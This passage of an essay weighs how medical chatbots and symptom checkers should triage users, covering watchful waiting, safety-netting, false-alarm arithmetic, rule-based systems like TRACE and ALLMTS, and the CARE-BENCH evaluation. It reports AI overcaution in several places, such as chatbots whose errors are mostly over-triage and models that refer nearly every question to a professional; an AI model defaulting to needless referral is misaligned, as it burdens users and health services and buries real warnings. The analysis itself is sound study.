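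The test was also poor at ruling out disease. Of every 1,000 patients, about 85 turned out to have an infection, an autoimmune disease or cancer, and half of them had normal results. A normal result lowered a patient's chance of disease only from 8.5% to 6%, so a doctor who used it to give the "all clear" would often have reassured patients falsely.

Blood tests in general do somewhat better. In *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)* (Watson, Burrell and colleagues, 2023), clinicians in 57 UK practices reviewed the records of 2,572 patients who had recently had blood tests. Only 27% of the patients had entirely normal results. Tests led to or confirmed a diagnosis in 6% of all patients, and in 10% of those whose doctor was investigating a symptom. Many people would think a one-in-ten chance of an answer is well worth a blood test. The reviewers thought about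 a quarter of patients had at least one unnecessary test, but they were judging with hindsight.

A doctor's reason for ordering a test affects how they read the result. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, Houben, van der Weijden and colleagues (2010) asked 87 Dutch family doctors to record why they ordered blood tests and how they interpreted the results. Patients had ten tests on average, and 64% had at least one abnormal result. Doctors interpreted 66% of abnormal results as normal when they had ordered the tests to reassure the patient, but only 28% when they were trying to confirm a disease.

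This reasoning is mostly sound, because a slightly odd value means little in someone who is unlikely to be ill. But if the doctor will dismiss most abnormal results, the test has little chance of changing the decision, and the patient was probably below the testing threshold. Another drawback was that doctors offered further investigations to 9% of the patients whose "reassurance" tests came back abnormal, and to none of those whose results were normal. A chatbot user who sees a value in red on a results page at night has no doctor there to explain that it may mean little.

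### Whether a normal result reassures

Many doctors order tests for peace of mind, expecting that a normal result will provide it. In a 2013 review, the researchers Rolfe and Burton pooled 14 randomised trials, with 3,828 patients, that compared testing with not testing when serious disease was unlikely. Petrie and Sherriff, in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, summarise the results:

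- Three trials measured worry about illness and found no clear effect.
- Two trials measured general anxiety and found no effect.
- Ten trials measured whether symptoms persisted, and the odds were almost identical with and without a test.
- Eleven trials counted later visits to a doctor. Their results varied widely, but once the reviewers left out the outlying trials, testing lowered the odds of a later visit by 23%.

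The result on worry is the least certain, because the three trials are compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of worry to a 39% rise. A modest benefit is still possible. Testing did reduce visits, but it was expensive. Doctors had to test 16 to 26 patients to prevent one visit, depending on the symptom, and the physician Kurt Kroenke put the cost at $4,000 to $16,000 per visit avoided, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn't reassuring after all* (2013).

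TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* points out that Rolfe and Burton's conclusion applies only to people whose chance of serious disease is between about 0.5% and 3%. The 40-year-old's 4% is slightly above that range, though it includes anaemia, which is often easy to treat. Most of the trials studied endoscopy for indigestion, many date from the 1980s, and none took place in an emergency department. The review measured how patients felt and what they did afterwards, so it can't show how many diseases go undetected without a test.

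Petrie and Sherriff suggest that normal results reassure patients so little because patients often have their own theory of what is wrong by the time the result arrives, and may take "normal" to mean that the doctor hasn't found it yet. They recommend explaining before the test what a normal result would mean. They also think suggesting a likely harmless cause works better than saying that nothing is seriously wrong, though very anxious patients need more help than this.

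If a chatbot tells a tired user who has had no tests, "It's probably nothing, so try not to worry," that may soothe them for an evening, but they are still tired and don't know why. "You had flu last month, and people often feel drained for several weeks afterwards" gives them a reason and a prediction they can check. But if the explanation is wrong, a convincing one may keep an ill person at home for longer than a vague one would, so the chatbot should also give a date by which the user ought to feel better.

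There is some evidence that explanations help. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes research on back pain by Adrian Traeger and colleagues, in which structured education prevented one later visit for every 17 patients. Rolfe and Burton found that tests prevented about one for every 20. These numbers come from different trials, so they don't show that education reassures better than tests. But education can't cause a false alarm, as a test can.

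### Safety-netting

Waiting is only safe if the person knows when to stop. The British GP Roger Neighbour introduced the term safety-netting in 1987 and built it around three questions for the doctor: what should happen if I'm right, how will I know if I'm wrong, and what would I do then? Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, reviewed 95 documents on how to turn the answers into advice for the patient. An advisor can do it in these steps:

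1. Say what is uncertain. Give the most likely explanation, and admit that it could be wrong.
2. Say what to watch for. "If it gets worse" is too vague, so name the changes that would suggest something more serious.
3. Say by when the problem should have improved. Without a date, a person can go on waiting for months.
4. Say where to go and how fast. Night sweats and chest pain call for different services at different speeds.
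5. Invite the person to come back even if nothing has changed. Some patients don't return with the same symptom because they are afraid of wasting the doctor's time.
6. Check that the person understands the plan and agrees to it, including who is responsible for the next step, and put it in writing.

*Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* uses a definition that counts the person's own concern as a reason to seek help, even if none of the listed changes has occurred.

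A poor version for the 40-year-old might read:

> Three weeks of tiredness is very common and usually due to stress or poor sleep. Rest, plenty of water and some exercise may help. I'd suggest seeing a doctor if it gets worse.

Every sentence is reasonable, but the advice gives no date and doesn't explain what "worse" means. Someone whose tiredness stays exactly the same for six months would have followed it perfectly. A better version, for a user who has already said that they have no red flags, might be:

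> Nothing you've told me points to a serious illness, but I can't examine you and I don't know the cause. Your broken sleep is the most likely explanation. If that's right, you should feel clearly better within three weeks of sleeping properly. If you're still tired in three weeks, I recommend booking a routine appointment with your doctor, even if nothing else has changed, and asking whether you need a blood test. I suggest putting the date in your calendar now. You need to see a doctor this week if you lose weight without trying, have a fever that won't go away, wake up drenched in sweat, bruise for no reason or get breathless doing things you normally find easy. You need medical help the same day if you become very thirsty and pass much more urine than usual, and an ambulance if you have chest pain, faint or struggle to breathe while resting. You can also see a doctor sooner if you're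 worried, even without any of these signs. Is there a doctor you could get to within a few days?

After the three weeks, the user will have been tired for six weeks, which is when Elbaroumi counts fatigue as chronic. The last question matters because the plan would have to change if the answer were no.

Leaving out these details can harm patients. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions* examined Dutch malpractice claims, including one from a patient who lived with a fracture for a long time. The patient said this happened because the doctor never told them to return if the pain persisted. Other patients objected to how certain their doctor had sounded. Claims cover only cases where waiting went badly, so they don't show how often this happens.

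The evidence that good safety-netting prevents harm is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Of the 64 research articles in Friedemann Smith and colleagues' review, 36 were qualitative studies, such as interviews, and only two were randomised trials. The steps are sensible and take little effort, but nobody knows how many late diagnoses they prevent.

### When waiting is dangerous

Watchful waiting fails when a disease can do serious damage before the wait is over. A heart attack, sepsis or bacterial meningitis can kill within hours or days, so a four-week wait is unacceptable if one of them is a realistic possibility. The trials don't support waiting in such cases either, since VAMPIRE left out patients who alarmed their doctor. But a wait can be much shorter. The parent of a feverish child who seems well might check the child every few hours and press a glass against any rash.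 A rash that doesn't fade under the glass can be a sign of meningococcal disease and needs emergency care.

Cancer presents a different problem, because one wait can follow another. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites an audit in which 12.5% of patients waited more than 60 days between first reporting symptoms to a GP and being referred for suspected cancer. It also cites figures on 3,298 UK patients whose cancer was found in an emergency, 41% of whom had seen a GP at least three times in the preceding weeks and months. Looking back only at people who had cancer makes the mistake seem obvious and leaves out the far larger number who had the same symptoms and recovered. Still, the figures are a good reason not to extend a wait repeatedly. If the 40-year-old returns after three weeks with the same tiredness, the chatbot shouldn't suggest waiting another three.

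The risk of waiting also depends on age and other symptoms. UK guidelines recommend urgent investigation when the chance of cancer exceeds 3%. White, Renzi and colleagues (2023), in *Underlying cancer risk among patients with fatigue and other vague symptoms*, calculated the age at which patients with new fatigue and no alarm symptoms exceed this threshold. Men do so at 59 if they have also lost weight, and at 65 if they also have abdominal pain. Women do so at 65 with weight loss and at 79 with abdominal pain.

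With anaemia, the risk passes 3% at age 57 in men and 62 in women. This complicates the case for waiting, because finding anaemia usually takes a blood test. A 60-year-old man whose only symptom is tiredness might reasonably wait if his blood count is normal but need urgent investigation if it shows anaemia, so testing early could change the decision. The case for waiting is much stronger at 40.

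### Waiting without a doctor

In VAMPIRE, the wait began only after a doctor had examined the patient and felt no alarm. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, give an idea of how reliable that judgement is. They asked 155 Spanish GPs to record their gut feeling after seeing patients with a new problem, then checked the patients' records. Within two months, 4.6% of the patients had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The doctors had felt alarmed about 59% of those diagnosed. Of the patients who hadn't alarmed their doctor, 2.5% had such a diagnosis.

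A chatbot that advised all such patients to wait would therefore leave nearly twice as many seriously ill people per thousand waiting as one with a doctor's instincts. Asking about red flags would close part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the doctors' alarm still predicted disease after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and symptoms linked to cancer. The Spanish figures may overstate the doctors' skill, though, because the doctors ordered more tests for patients who alarmed them and so had more chances to find disease.

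The Dutch patients could also go back to the same doctor, since everyone in the Netherlands registers with one practice. Van Bokhoven and colleagues warn that waiting may be harder to introduce where patients see a different doctor each time. It is even harder to introduce for chatbot users who have no regular doctor.

To offer comparable waiting, a chatbot would have to ask about red flags, age, existing illnesses and medicines before suggesting a wait. Besides writing good instructions, it would have to contact the user on the agreed date and compare the new answers with the old ones. Some GP practices already use software for safety-netting, and *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety* proposes a way to evaluate such tools.

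A chatbot would also need someone to hand the user over to. *Governing the attention dividend*, an article on how clinicians could use the time that AI saves them, argues that a named clinician or team member should be responsible for follow-up. It distinguishes reassurance from false reassurance on the grounds that "the safety lies in the follow-up, not in the tone". By that standard, a chatbot's warm, well-written answer is not safe reassurance if the chatbot never contacts the user again.

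Defenders of waiting can reply that many doctors don't meet this standard either. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* analysed 77 consultations. Doctors gave full safety-netting advice in 26, partial advice in 33 and none in 18, and they seldom discussed uncertainty. A chatbot can give complete written instructions every time, and the user can reread them later.

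They can also point out that a doctor may well recommend the same wait. A Dutch GP who follows the guideline would tell the 40-year-old to come back in four weeks, so an immediate appointment might add little except a physical examination and the doctor's instinct. Those are worth having, but the user can often get them without losing the benefits of waiting, by booking a routine appointment now for the day the wait ends and cancelling it if the tiredness has gone. Where the next free appointment is three weeks away, this takes no longer than waiting alone, and the user already has an appointment if they don't recover.

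## The case for sending people to care when in doubt

A chatbot that advises a user to wait has to judge, without an examination, that nothing urgent is wrong. Defenders of a more cautious approach think it should send the user to a professional when it isn't sure. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases the use of health services. If someone with chest pain is having a heart attack, they may die if they go to bed instead of to hospital, whereas an unnecessary visit would take up an evening.

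When an advisor sends someone to care needlessly, the nurse or doctor who examines them usually catches the mistake and sends them home. After false reassurance, nobody reassesses the person unless they get worse and recognise it.

Doubt can matter even when an emergency is unlikely. In the earlier example of the dizzy user, the advisor should recommend going to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above 1%. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the user has mentioned everything important, in which case the chance of an emergency is 0.2%, and a 25% chance that they have left out something serious, in which case it is 4%. The weighted average is 1.15%, so the advisor should send the user to hospital, even though the most likely figure, 0.2%, is far below the threshold.

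If one more question could reveal the missing fact, the advisor should usually ask it first. The argument for sending people to care is strongest when only an examination can settle the matter, as with an irregular heartbeat or the pressure inside a painful eye. Care can mean a routine appointment rather than a hospital visit, as it would for the tired 40-year-old.

### What symptom checkers did in 2015

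Symptom checkers are apps and websites that ask set questions about symptoms and return possible causes and a recommended level of care. They have been available for more than a decade, and many early ones gave very cautious advice, so their record shows how sending people to care when in doubt works in practice.

Hannah Semigran and colleagues published the first systematic audit of symptom checkers in the *BMJ* in 2015. They tested 23 of them with 45 vignettes, which are short written patient cases with an agreed answer about the level of care the patient needs. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes the method, which most later studies have copied. Fifteen vignettes were emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung; fifteen required a doctor but not an emergency department, such as an ear infection; and fifteen required only self-care, such as a cold. Two doctors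 rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. Someone who was not involved in the ratings typed the cases into the apps.

The apps gave the right advice for 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-emergencies and 33% of the self-care cases. The self-care figure is low partly because four of the 15 apps that gave triage advice never recommended self-care. One of them, iTriage, always recommended emergency care.

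In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2015 data and found another sign that the caution was built into the apps. In the 151 cases where an app listed the correct diagnosis first, it still got the urgency wrong 57 times. Of those errors, 52 were over-triage, which means the apps could identify a minor illness and still send the person to care.

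### Less caution by 2020

Schmieding and colleagues also repeated the audit in 2020 with the same 45 vignettes and 22 symptom checkers. The median app's accuracy hardly changed, going from 59% in 2015 to about 56% in 2020, but the number of over-triage errors for every under-triage error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The table covers the apps that could recommend self-care, 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020.

| Type of vignette | Correct advice, 2015 | Correct advice, 2020 | Sent to emergency care, 2015 | Sent to emergency care, 2020 |
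|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 79% | 57% | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergency | 58% | 72% | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care | 46% | 46% | 18% | 3% |

The 2020 apps sent far fewer people with minor problems to the emergency department, but missed about twice as many emergencies. In nearly all of the missed emergencies, the apps still told people to see a doctor, but less urgently. They told people to stay at home in only 7% of these cases.

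Part of the change comes from comparing different products, since only eight of the 15 apps from 2015 were still available. One person entered all the cases in 2020. The vignettes had also been public for five years, so developers could have tuned their apps to them. That would have made the 2020 apps look better than they were, so it can't explain the missed emergencies.

### Apps, language models and laypeople

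An advisor is useful only if it does better than the user would alone. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies to make that comparison. The table shows the average share of cases in which each group chose the right level of care.

| Level of care needed | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
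|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75% | 67% | 68% |
| Urgent | 53% | 17% | 50% |
| Non-emergency | 70% | 94% | 71% |
| Self-care | 42% | 11% | 36% |

The language models did extremely well on cases that needed an ordinary appointment and very badly on cases that were more urgent or less urgent, probably because they recommended an ordinary appointment for almost everything. Only four of the studies tested language models, mostly versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 that are now several generations old, and the figure for urgent cases comes from one study. Newer chatbots still lean towards caution in at least some fields. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), 97% of the errors were over-triage.

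The accuracy of individual symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Kopka and colleagues also found that 17 of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, most often because they used textbook cases that are clearer than what real people type.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, go further and argue that neither vignettes nor patients recruited at clinics are good enough. They say researchers should recruit people at home before they fall ill, and record each episode of symptoms and the care that follows. This matters for the precautionary argument because emergencies are much rarer among people at home than in the vignettes, and false alarms depend heavily on how common emergencies are.

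Studies with real patients are more encouraging about safety. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports under-triage rates between 2% and 17% and no serious harm that the original studies attributed to the tools. In one of those studies, 14 of 126 assessments advised less urgent care than the patient needed, but none of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested one symptom checker on real cases that had been officially reported because they were triaged wrongly. The tool was accurate in 91% of them and safe in 94%, which is a good result for cases that had already been misjudged once, though it covers only one product.

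### False alarms when emergencies are rare

The main objection to sending people to care when in doubt is that most of them will have nothing urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 10,000 conversations about symptoms are emergencies, and that the advisor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It would catch 95 of the 100 emergencies and miss 5. It would also send 1,980 of the other 9,900 people to hospital, so fewer than 5% of the people it sent would have an emergency.

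The next table compares this advisor with others. The rows for apps and laypeople use the median sensitivity and specificity that Schmieding and colleagues measured on the vignettes, and the other rates are invented. The last column adds 99 units for each emergency caught and subtracts 1 for each false alarm, using the values from the example of the dizzy user.

| Who decides | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Share of escalations that are real | Net benefit in units |
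|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor that sends everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 0 |
| Very cautious advisor (99% and 60%) | 99 | 3,960 | 2.4% | 5,800 |
| Cautious advisor (95% and 80%) | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% | 7,400 |
| Median app, 2015 (86% and 82%) | 86 | 1,770 | 4.6% | 6,700 |
| Median layperson (73% and 90%) | 73 | 990 | 6.9% | 6,300 |
| Median app, 2020 (52% and 93%) | 52 | 660 | 7.3% | 4,500 |

An advisor can therefore be wrong in more than 95% of the cases it escalates and still do a lot of good. Using these values, the cautious apps of 2015 did better than laypeople, and the 2020 apps did worse than both because they missed so many emergencies.

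But an advisor can be too cautious even when a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless trip. Moving from the cautious advisor to the very cautious one catches 4 more emergencies but adds 1,980 false alarms, or 495 per emergency, which is five times the justified limit of 99. "When in doubt, send them" is good advice only while catching one more emergency adds no more than 99 false alarms, and an advisor that ignores this limit ends up sending everyone.

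The result also depends on how much harm a needless trip does. If each one does 5 units of harm rather than 1, the cautious advisor's false alarms total 9,900 units, which outweighs the 9,405 it gains. The median app of 2015 would also do net harm, while laypeople deciding on their own would still have a net benefit of 2,300 units. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of caution is about how harmful a needless trip is, and nobody has measured that well.

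### What a needless visit costs

For a well-insured person who lives near a quiet hospital, a visit may take little more than an evening. It is a greater burden for somebody who has to pay for it or find childcare. The burden also grows with the number of people who get the same advice, because each of them lengthens the queue for the rest.

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that nearly 40% of visits to US emergency departments are not medically urgent. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* estimates that more than $4 billion a year is at stake in directing US patients to the right kind of care. Better advice could save some of that money, but over-cautious advice could add to the expense. KFF's poll implies that roughly 40 million US adults have used AI to help decide whether to seek care. If each asked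 one such question a year, and the invented error rates held, the advisor would recommend about 8 million needless trips a year.

People may also stop believing the warnings. Suppose that, after many false alarms, one in five people with a real emergency ignores the cautious advisor. Then only 76 of the 100 reach hospital. An advisor that catches only 85 emergencies, but whose warnings everyone believes, would get more of them there with far fewer false alarms. In practice, ignoring such advice isn't rare. In one study in the October 2026 review, 53% of the people a tool had triaged as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours, though some of them may have recovered or gone somewhere else.

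Defenders of caution can answer that most doubtful cases don't need an emergency department. A phone call to a nurse costs much less and still provides a second look. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* gives an example from a small comparison of chatbots with the UK health service's NHS 111 online symptom checker. Given a case of acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, NHS 111 recommended a call with one of its nurses rather than an immediate trip to hospital. The researchers counted this as under-triage but noted that the call provides a safety net.

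Suppose nurses phone all 2,075 people whom the cautious advisor would have sent to hospital, and the nurses have the same sensitivity and specificity as the advisor. If their errors are independent of the advisor's, they send 90 of the 95 emergencies and 396 of the 1,980 false alarms to hospital. Nearly one in five hospital trips is then necessary. However, the nurses miss 5 emergencies that the advisor caught, and somebody has to pay for the 2,075 phone calls and answer them quickly.

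### Writing the rules down

The other reply to the objection is that many false alarms come from letting a language model decide based on its general impression. Nurses who give advice by phone usually follow written guidelines on which questions to ask and what to do with each answer. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Marvin Kopka, who led the 2025 review, similarly argues that language models have more potential when built into apps with medical quality checks than when used through the manufacturers' own chat windows.

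Liu and colleagues built a system of this kind, called TriageMD, from 100 flowcharts in a family medical guide by the American Medical Association. One part of the system picks the flowchart that fits the user's complaint. Another checks whether each reply amounts to a clear yes or no. If so, the system moves to the next box, and if not, it asks again. The final box gives the advice, such as self-care, an appointment or emergency care.

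On conversations that other language models had written, the system picked the right flowchart 85% of the time and handled 99.1% of replies acceptably. If a flowchart has eight questions and the errors are independent, the system would handle all eight replies acceptably 93% of the time. Combined with the 85%, that leaves about 79% of conversations with the right flowchart and no misread reply. Some of the others would still end in the right advice by luck. Liu and colleagues tested whether the system follows the flowcharts, not whether the flowcharts send the right people to hospital.

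### TRACE and messages from new mothers in India

A system in daily use at Noora Health, a non-profit, shows more about what written rules can do. Noora runs a WhatsApp service for families in India who have recently had hospital care, mostly for pregnancy and birth. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month and need to spot emergencies quickly. At first, a language model checked each message against a list of danger signs and decided whether it was an emergency. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that this produced too many false alarms, and that nobody could fix errors without reading the model's reasoning one message at a time.

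They replaced it with TRACE, which splits the job in two:

1. A language model translates the message into English and picks out the symptoms, using a vocabulary in which clinicians have matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. It also notes context, such as the stage of pregnancy.
2. A fixed set of rules, 231 at the start, decides whether those symptoms are an emergency for this patient. The language model has no say in this step.

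Under the rules, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. A baby moving less than usual is an emergency only in the second and third trimesters.

Jagga and colleagues compared the systems on 427 real messages. Two of their own clinicians had labelled every message, and the senior one decided when they disagreed. By those labels, 147 messages were emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the rates the paper reports.

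| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Language model with the written rules in its instructions | 123 | 87 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 |

On this test, TRACE caught 36 more emergencies than the old system and raised 29 more false alarms, a trade well worth making by any of the values used above. Most of the gain came from writing the rules down, since a language model that just read them did about as well as TRACE.

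TRACE's advantage is that people can find and repair its mistakes. For example, it missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule for severe high blood pressure covered only women already in the high-risk group. A clinician can widen such a rule without changing the language model. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the system went into use in June 2026.

TRACE has since triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as over-escalations, and they did not report more missed emergencies than before. In the test, 38% of flagged messages were false alarms, but different people judged those messages, and the messages themselves may have differed. Jagga and colleagues warn that nurses working under time pressure make mistakes when they correct the system, so some false alarms probably went unmarked. They also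 give no matching figure for the old system, so we can't tell how far false alarms fell.

Emergencies are also far more common among these families than among people who ask a general chatbot about a symptom. If TRACE had the same sensitivity and specificity in the hypothetical 10,000 conversations, it would catch 81 of the 100 emergencies and raise about 2,580 false alarms, so only 3% of its escalations would be for real emergencies. False alarms matter less in India because the nurses review what TRACE flags before anyone goes to hospital. A trial of the whole WhatsApp service will measure whether it improves patients' health.

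### ALLMTS and the nurses' guidelines

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report a much larger fall in false alarms. Their system follows 314 commercial guidelines that nurses use to advise adults by phone after hours. It starts from a nurse's written note of the call and works in four steps:

1. It picks out the patient's age, sex and main complaint.
2. It chooses the guideline that fits the complaint.
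3. It answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. One question asks whether the patient is vomiting blood or black material that looks like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once.
4. It goes through the answers from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first yes decides the disposition.

The same language model without the guidelines over-triaged 44% of the 566 test cases and was right in 47%. ALLMTS over-triaged 2% and was right in 95%. Under-triage also fell, from 10% to 4%, so the drop in false alarms didn't come from missing more serious cases. As with TRACE, most of the benefit came from having the rules at all. When the researchers pasted the chosen guideline into the model's instructions and let it decide, it was right in 90% of cases.

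These results depend on how the researchers designed the test. The organisation that wrote the guidelines also wrote the 566 cases, and built each case around one question in one guideline. The correct answer was the one in the guideline, out of 14 possible dispositions. A model without the guidelines could lose marks for choosing "go to the emergency department now" when the guideline's answer was to call the patient's doctor immediately. When the researchers asked the model to choose among only five broad levels of urgency, its over-triage rate was 25%.

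Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and also tested ALLMTS on vignettes by other people. It was right in 41% of one set and in 58% of the 37 suitable vignettes from Semigran's audit, the latter about the same as the median symptom checker in 2015. The researchers' clinical experts thought the Semigran vignettes had too little detail to reach a disposition without asking another question.

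ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. This is reasonable when a nurse has already asked the important questions, but it is a serious problem in a chatbot, because a dizzy user who types one sentence may have weakness on one side and not think to say so. A guideline that assumes unmentioned symptoms are absent will produce few false alarms but miss the stroke.

Written guidelines can also produce many false alarms with real patients. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* tested an app based on the Manchester Triage System, a written method that many emergency departments use. The participants were stable adults who had walked into an emergency department. The app over-triaged 55% of those aged 18 to 39 and 42% of those aged 60 or more. The rate was above 70% for headache and lower back pain, which are usually harmless but occasionally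 very serious. Despite these false alarms, the app also under-triaged 11.5% of the oldest group.

### Who pays for each mistake

A company that runs a chatbot has more to lose from falsely reassuring users than from sending them to care needlessly. If a user dies after false reassurance, the family can blame the company and use the conversation as evidence. The cost of needless trips, even a million of them, falls on users, their insurers and hospitals.

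Suppose the company bears the full harm of a missed emergency but only a tenth of the harm of a needless trip. By the threshold formula, its own threshold for recommending hospital in the dizzy user's case is then 0.1% instead of 1%. It would accept 990 needless trips for each necessary one, ten times as many as the users' interests justify. But users may switch to another chatbot if theirs sends them to a doctor for every sore throat, which gives the company a reason to recommend fewer trips.

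In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four language models 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued, although the researchers had rated 34% of the questions as low in urgency. The models used stronger wording for more urgent questions. But if nearly every answer includes a referral, the referral alone gives users almost no information about urgency, and they have to judge it from the wording.

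Medical-device law creates a further incentive, because whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The United States exempts some software that supports medical decisions. Jagga and colleagues note that the exemption depends on whether someone can review the basis for each recommendation. It covers only tools for health professionals, so a symptom checker for patients can't rely on it. In the European Union, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it. A general-purpose chatbot can stay outside both sets of rules if its maker doesn't present it as a medical product.

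This rewards companies for denying that they give medical advice. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* examined eight products available in the UK. The makers of all eight stated in their terms of use that the products were "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment". Yet five of the products had been registered by their makers as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, and seven told users how urgently to seek care.

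OpenAI has been more open about the purpose of ChatGPT Health, which it says can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". This is triage, and a company that offers triage has to choose, explicitly or not, how many needless visits it will accept for each emergency it catches. With a system like TRACE, a clinician can at least read the rules and change the ones that send too many people to hospital.

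## The case for asking questions before giving any advice

People who want the advisor to ask first see a question as the easiest way to gather evidence. They object to alarming advice as much as to soothing advice. If the advisor doesn't know whether a tired 40-year-old has lost weight, "get some rest" and "see a doctor this week" are both guesses.

Early advice can also end the conversation. Hua and colleagues point out that a user may start following advice to monitor a symptom before mentioning how severe it is or what other illnesses they have. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) argues that some wrong answers come from a missing fact about the user rather than a gap in the model's medical knowledge. It proposes listing the explanations that fit the message, finding the unknown fact that best separates them, and asking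 the user for it. For a dizzy user, asking "is one side of your body weak?" distinguishes a stroke from a skipped meal much better than asking "how old are you?"

### How often chatbots ask

Hua and colleagues released CARE-BENCH in August 2026 to test whether chatbots choose the right action at the right time. They rebuilt real medical dialogues, online consultations and patient messages into 500 cases, with the facts revealed in one to three stages. In one case, the user first describes stomach and back pain and asks what it could be. In the second stage, they add that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint whenever they stand up, and the right action is urgent care.

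The main test used 269 stages from 123 cases that the researchers had held back. Eleven models answered each stage twice, once with only the patient's text and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Another model then sorted every answer into one of the four actions. The table shows how often the models chose the right action.

| Right action | Stages | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction |
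|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models recognised emergencies far more often than cases where they needed more information. When they should have asked a question, their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment. They did this in 282 of 814 answers without the instruction and in 338 with it.

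The instruction therefore helped the models ask questions, but it also made them more likely to recommend professional care. Averaged over the 11 models, the rate of missed care (failing to recommend a professional when one was needed) fell from 31% to 14%. The rate of unnecessary care rose from 41% to 49% on average, and from 43% to 57% for GPT-5.5. A typical model missed care at 24 fewer stages and recommended it unnecessarily at about 10 more.

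A defender of caution would happily accept that trade. They could add that "unnecessary" is harsh, because it covers every stage at which the model should have asked first, and some of those users turn out to need a doctor once they say more. Hua and colleagues object to the models' timing. On the public part of the test, the models with the instruction were right in 74% of cases by the last stage, when all the facts were in, but right at every stage in only 35%.

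### The dizziness example

Some answers put their questions so late that the user may never reach them. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5. The answer began by telling the user to sit or lie down, avoid driving, sip water and eat something light. It then listed a dozen warning signs that call for an ambulance, and repeated many of them, attributing them to the US Centers for Disease Control and the Mayo Clinic. It next listed common causes, from low blood sugar to anxiety. It ended with four questions, including whether the room was spinning and whether the user could walk steadily.

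Each part is reasonable medical advice, but together they leave a dizzy person to work out what to do first. The answer also contradicts itself if the user takes it literally. It recommends an ambulance for any dizziness that is "new/severe", which describes most people who would type that message, straight after suggesting a sip of water. A shorter answer could put the same material in a usable order:

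> Sitting or lying down is safest, and you shouldn't drive. You need an ambulance now if one side of your body is weak or numb, you can't speak clearly, or you have chest pain, trouble breathing or a sudden severe headache. If you have none of those, did this start suddenly, can you walk in a straight line, and when did you last eat and drink?

### How far to trust the 33.5%

GPT-5.5 drafted, checked and revised the cases in CARE-BENCH. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases it flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 also sorted the answers, including its own. When two people checked 120 of its decisions, one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%. Errors of that size could move the 33.5% figure by several points, but the models probably still don't ask questions in most cases.

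The patients are also more cooperative than real ones. The next stage gives the missing facts no matter what the chatbot wrote, so the test can't show whether a question was clear enough to get a useful reply.

A third problem is that the researchers cut answers off at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. They estimate that this may have affected 14% of the answers without the instruction and 4% of those with it. A chatbot that puts its questions at the end, as in the dizziness example, would lose them first. Part of the rise from 19.0% to 33.5% may come from shorter answers rather than better judgement about when to ask.

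### Asking too much

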